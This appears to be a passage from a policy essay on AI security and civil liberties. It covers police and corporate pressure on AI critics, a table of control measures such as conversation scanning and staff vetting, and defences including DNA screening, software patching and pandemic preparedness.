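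The police had to investigate these crimes, and looking into the suspects' contacts was a normal part of that. But such inquiries quickly lead to people who have done nothing wrong. The suspect in the attack on Altman's home had posted in an online forum run by PauseAI, which campaigns lawfully to halt the development of the most powerful models. PauseAI condemned the attack and said the suspect had no role in the organisation. Detectives have good reason to read what the suspect wrote there, but no comparable reason to keep records on everyone else in the forum.

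Police have mostly acted against AI protesters for blocking doors. They arrested members of Stop AI at OpenAI's offices in February 2025, and prosecutors took the case to court. Such blockades are peaceful but illegal, so these arrests do not show that police were targeting protesters for their opinions. No files comparable to those on COINTELPRO have come to light, although COINTELPRO stayed secret for 15 years. NSPM-7 gives American investigators a reason to take an interest in campaigners, since it lists anti-capitalism among the motives for political violence.

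The clearest pressure on lawful critics has come from a company. In 2025, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it. A sheriff's deputy delivered one subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, which had supported California's AI safety law. OpenAI sought private messages about that law and said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side of the case, but messages about a state bill had little to do with him. A small charity may hesitate to criticise a company that can demand its correspondence.

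### Fear of individuals and fear of rivals

These practices fall at different levels of control, and most of them come from fear of individuals.

| Practice | Level of control | Main fear |
|---|---|---|
| Removing hacking material from training | Guarding materials and tools | Individuals and criminal groups |
| Identity checks for sensitive uses | Vetting people with access | Individuals, and some foreign hackers |
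| Scanning every conversation | Monitoring the whole population of users | Individuals |
| Reviewing and reporting flagged accounts | Watching named suspects | Individuals |
| Investigating threats to AI companies | Watching named suspects | Individuals |
| Screening and monitoring AI staff | Vetting people with access | Rival states |
| Excluding foreign nationals from models | Vetting by nationality | Rival states |

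When the main fear is of rival states, it is that they will steal a technology or use it to attack. Neither Canada nor OpenAI was responding to a foreign threat of retaliation when they changed the rules on reporting users. The motives behind China's draft export controls of October 2026 come closer to being mixed. Baptista reports that the controls would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware, on the grounds that it endangers infrastructure, the defence industry and government systems. Both private hackers and foreign governments might attack these targets.

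### Screening DNA, patching software and preparing for pandemics

Stronger defences would reduce the need to know what people are thinking. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of protection. The analysis argues that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that stopping a state's weapons programme mostly requires deterrence.

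DNA screening is the best example, because it examines an order instead of a person's opinions. It has to keep up with AI. In a paper in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed the DNA encoding them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. The remaining 3 per cent matter less if the buyer also needs a verified laboratory address. Screening does little, however, if some suppliers refuse to take part or laboratories can make the sequences on their own machines.

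Open models lag behind closed ones by two to six months, so people defending software have roughly that long to use a new closed model before attackers have a free equivalent. Anthropic tried to use such an interval in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected technology companies and maintainers of important software to find and repair flaws. Moonshot argues that open models also help defenders, because organisations can use them to inspect old systems that nobody else looks after. Epoch AI's Firefox test shows that attackers can learn from a published repair where the flaw was, so developers need to deliver the repair to users almost immediately, but hospitals and water companies are often slow to install updates.

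Preparing for pandemics, as Toner recommends, would help against natural outbreaks as well as deliberate ones. Laboratories can test sewage for new pathogens, for example, without identifying anyone. Preparing could also spare people surveillance later, since a government that fails to contain an outbreak may start tracing everyone's movements.

None of this would have helped in Tumbler Ridge, where the killer used guns. Scanning conversations is most useful against attackers like that one, who confide in a company's chatbot and use ordinary weapons. A patient plotter who used an open-weight model to design a virus would never appear in an AI company's records, but might still have to order DNA.
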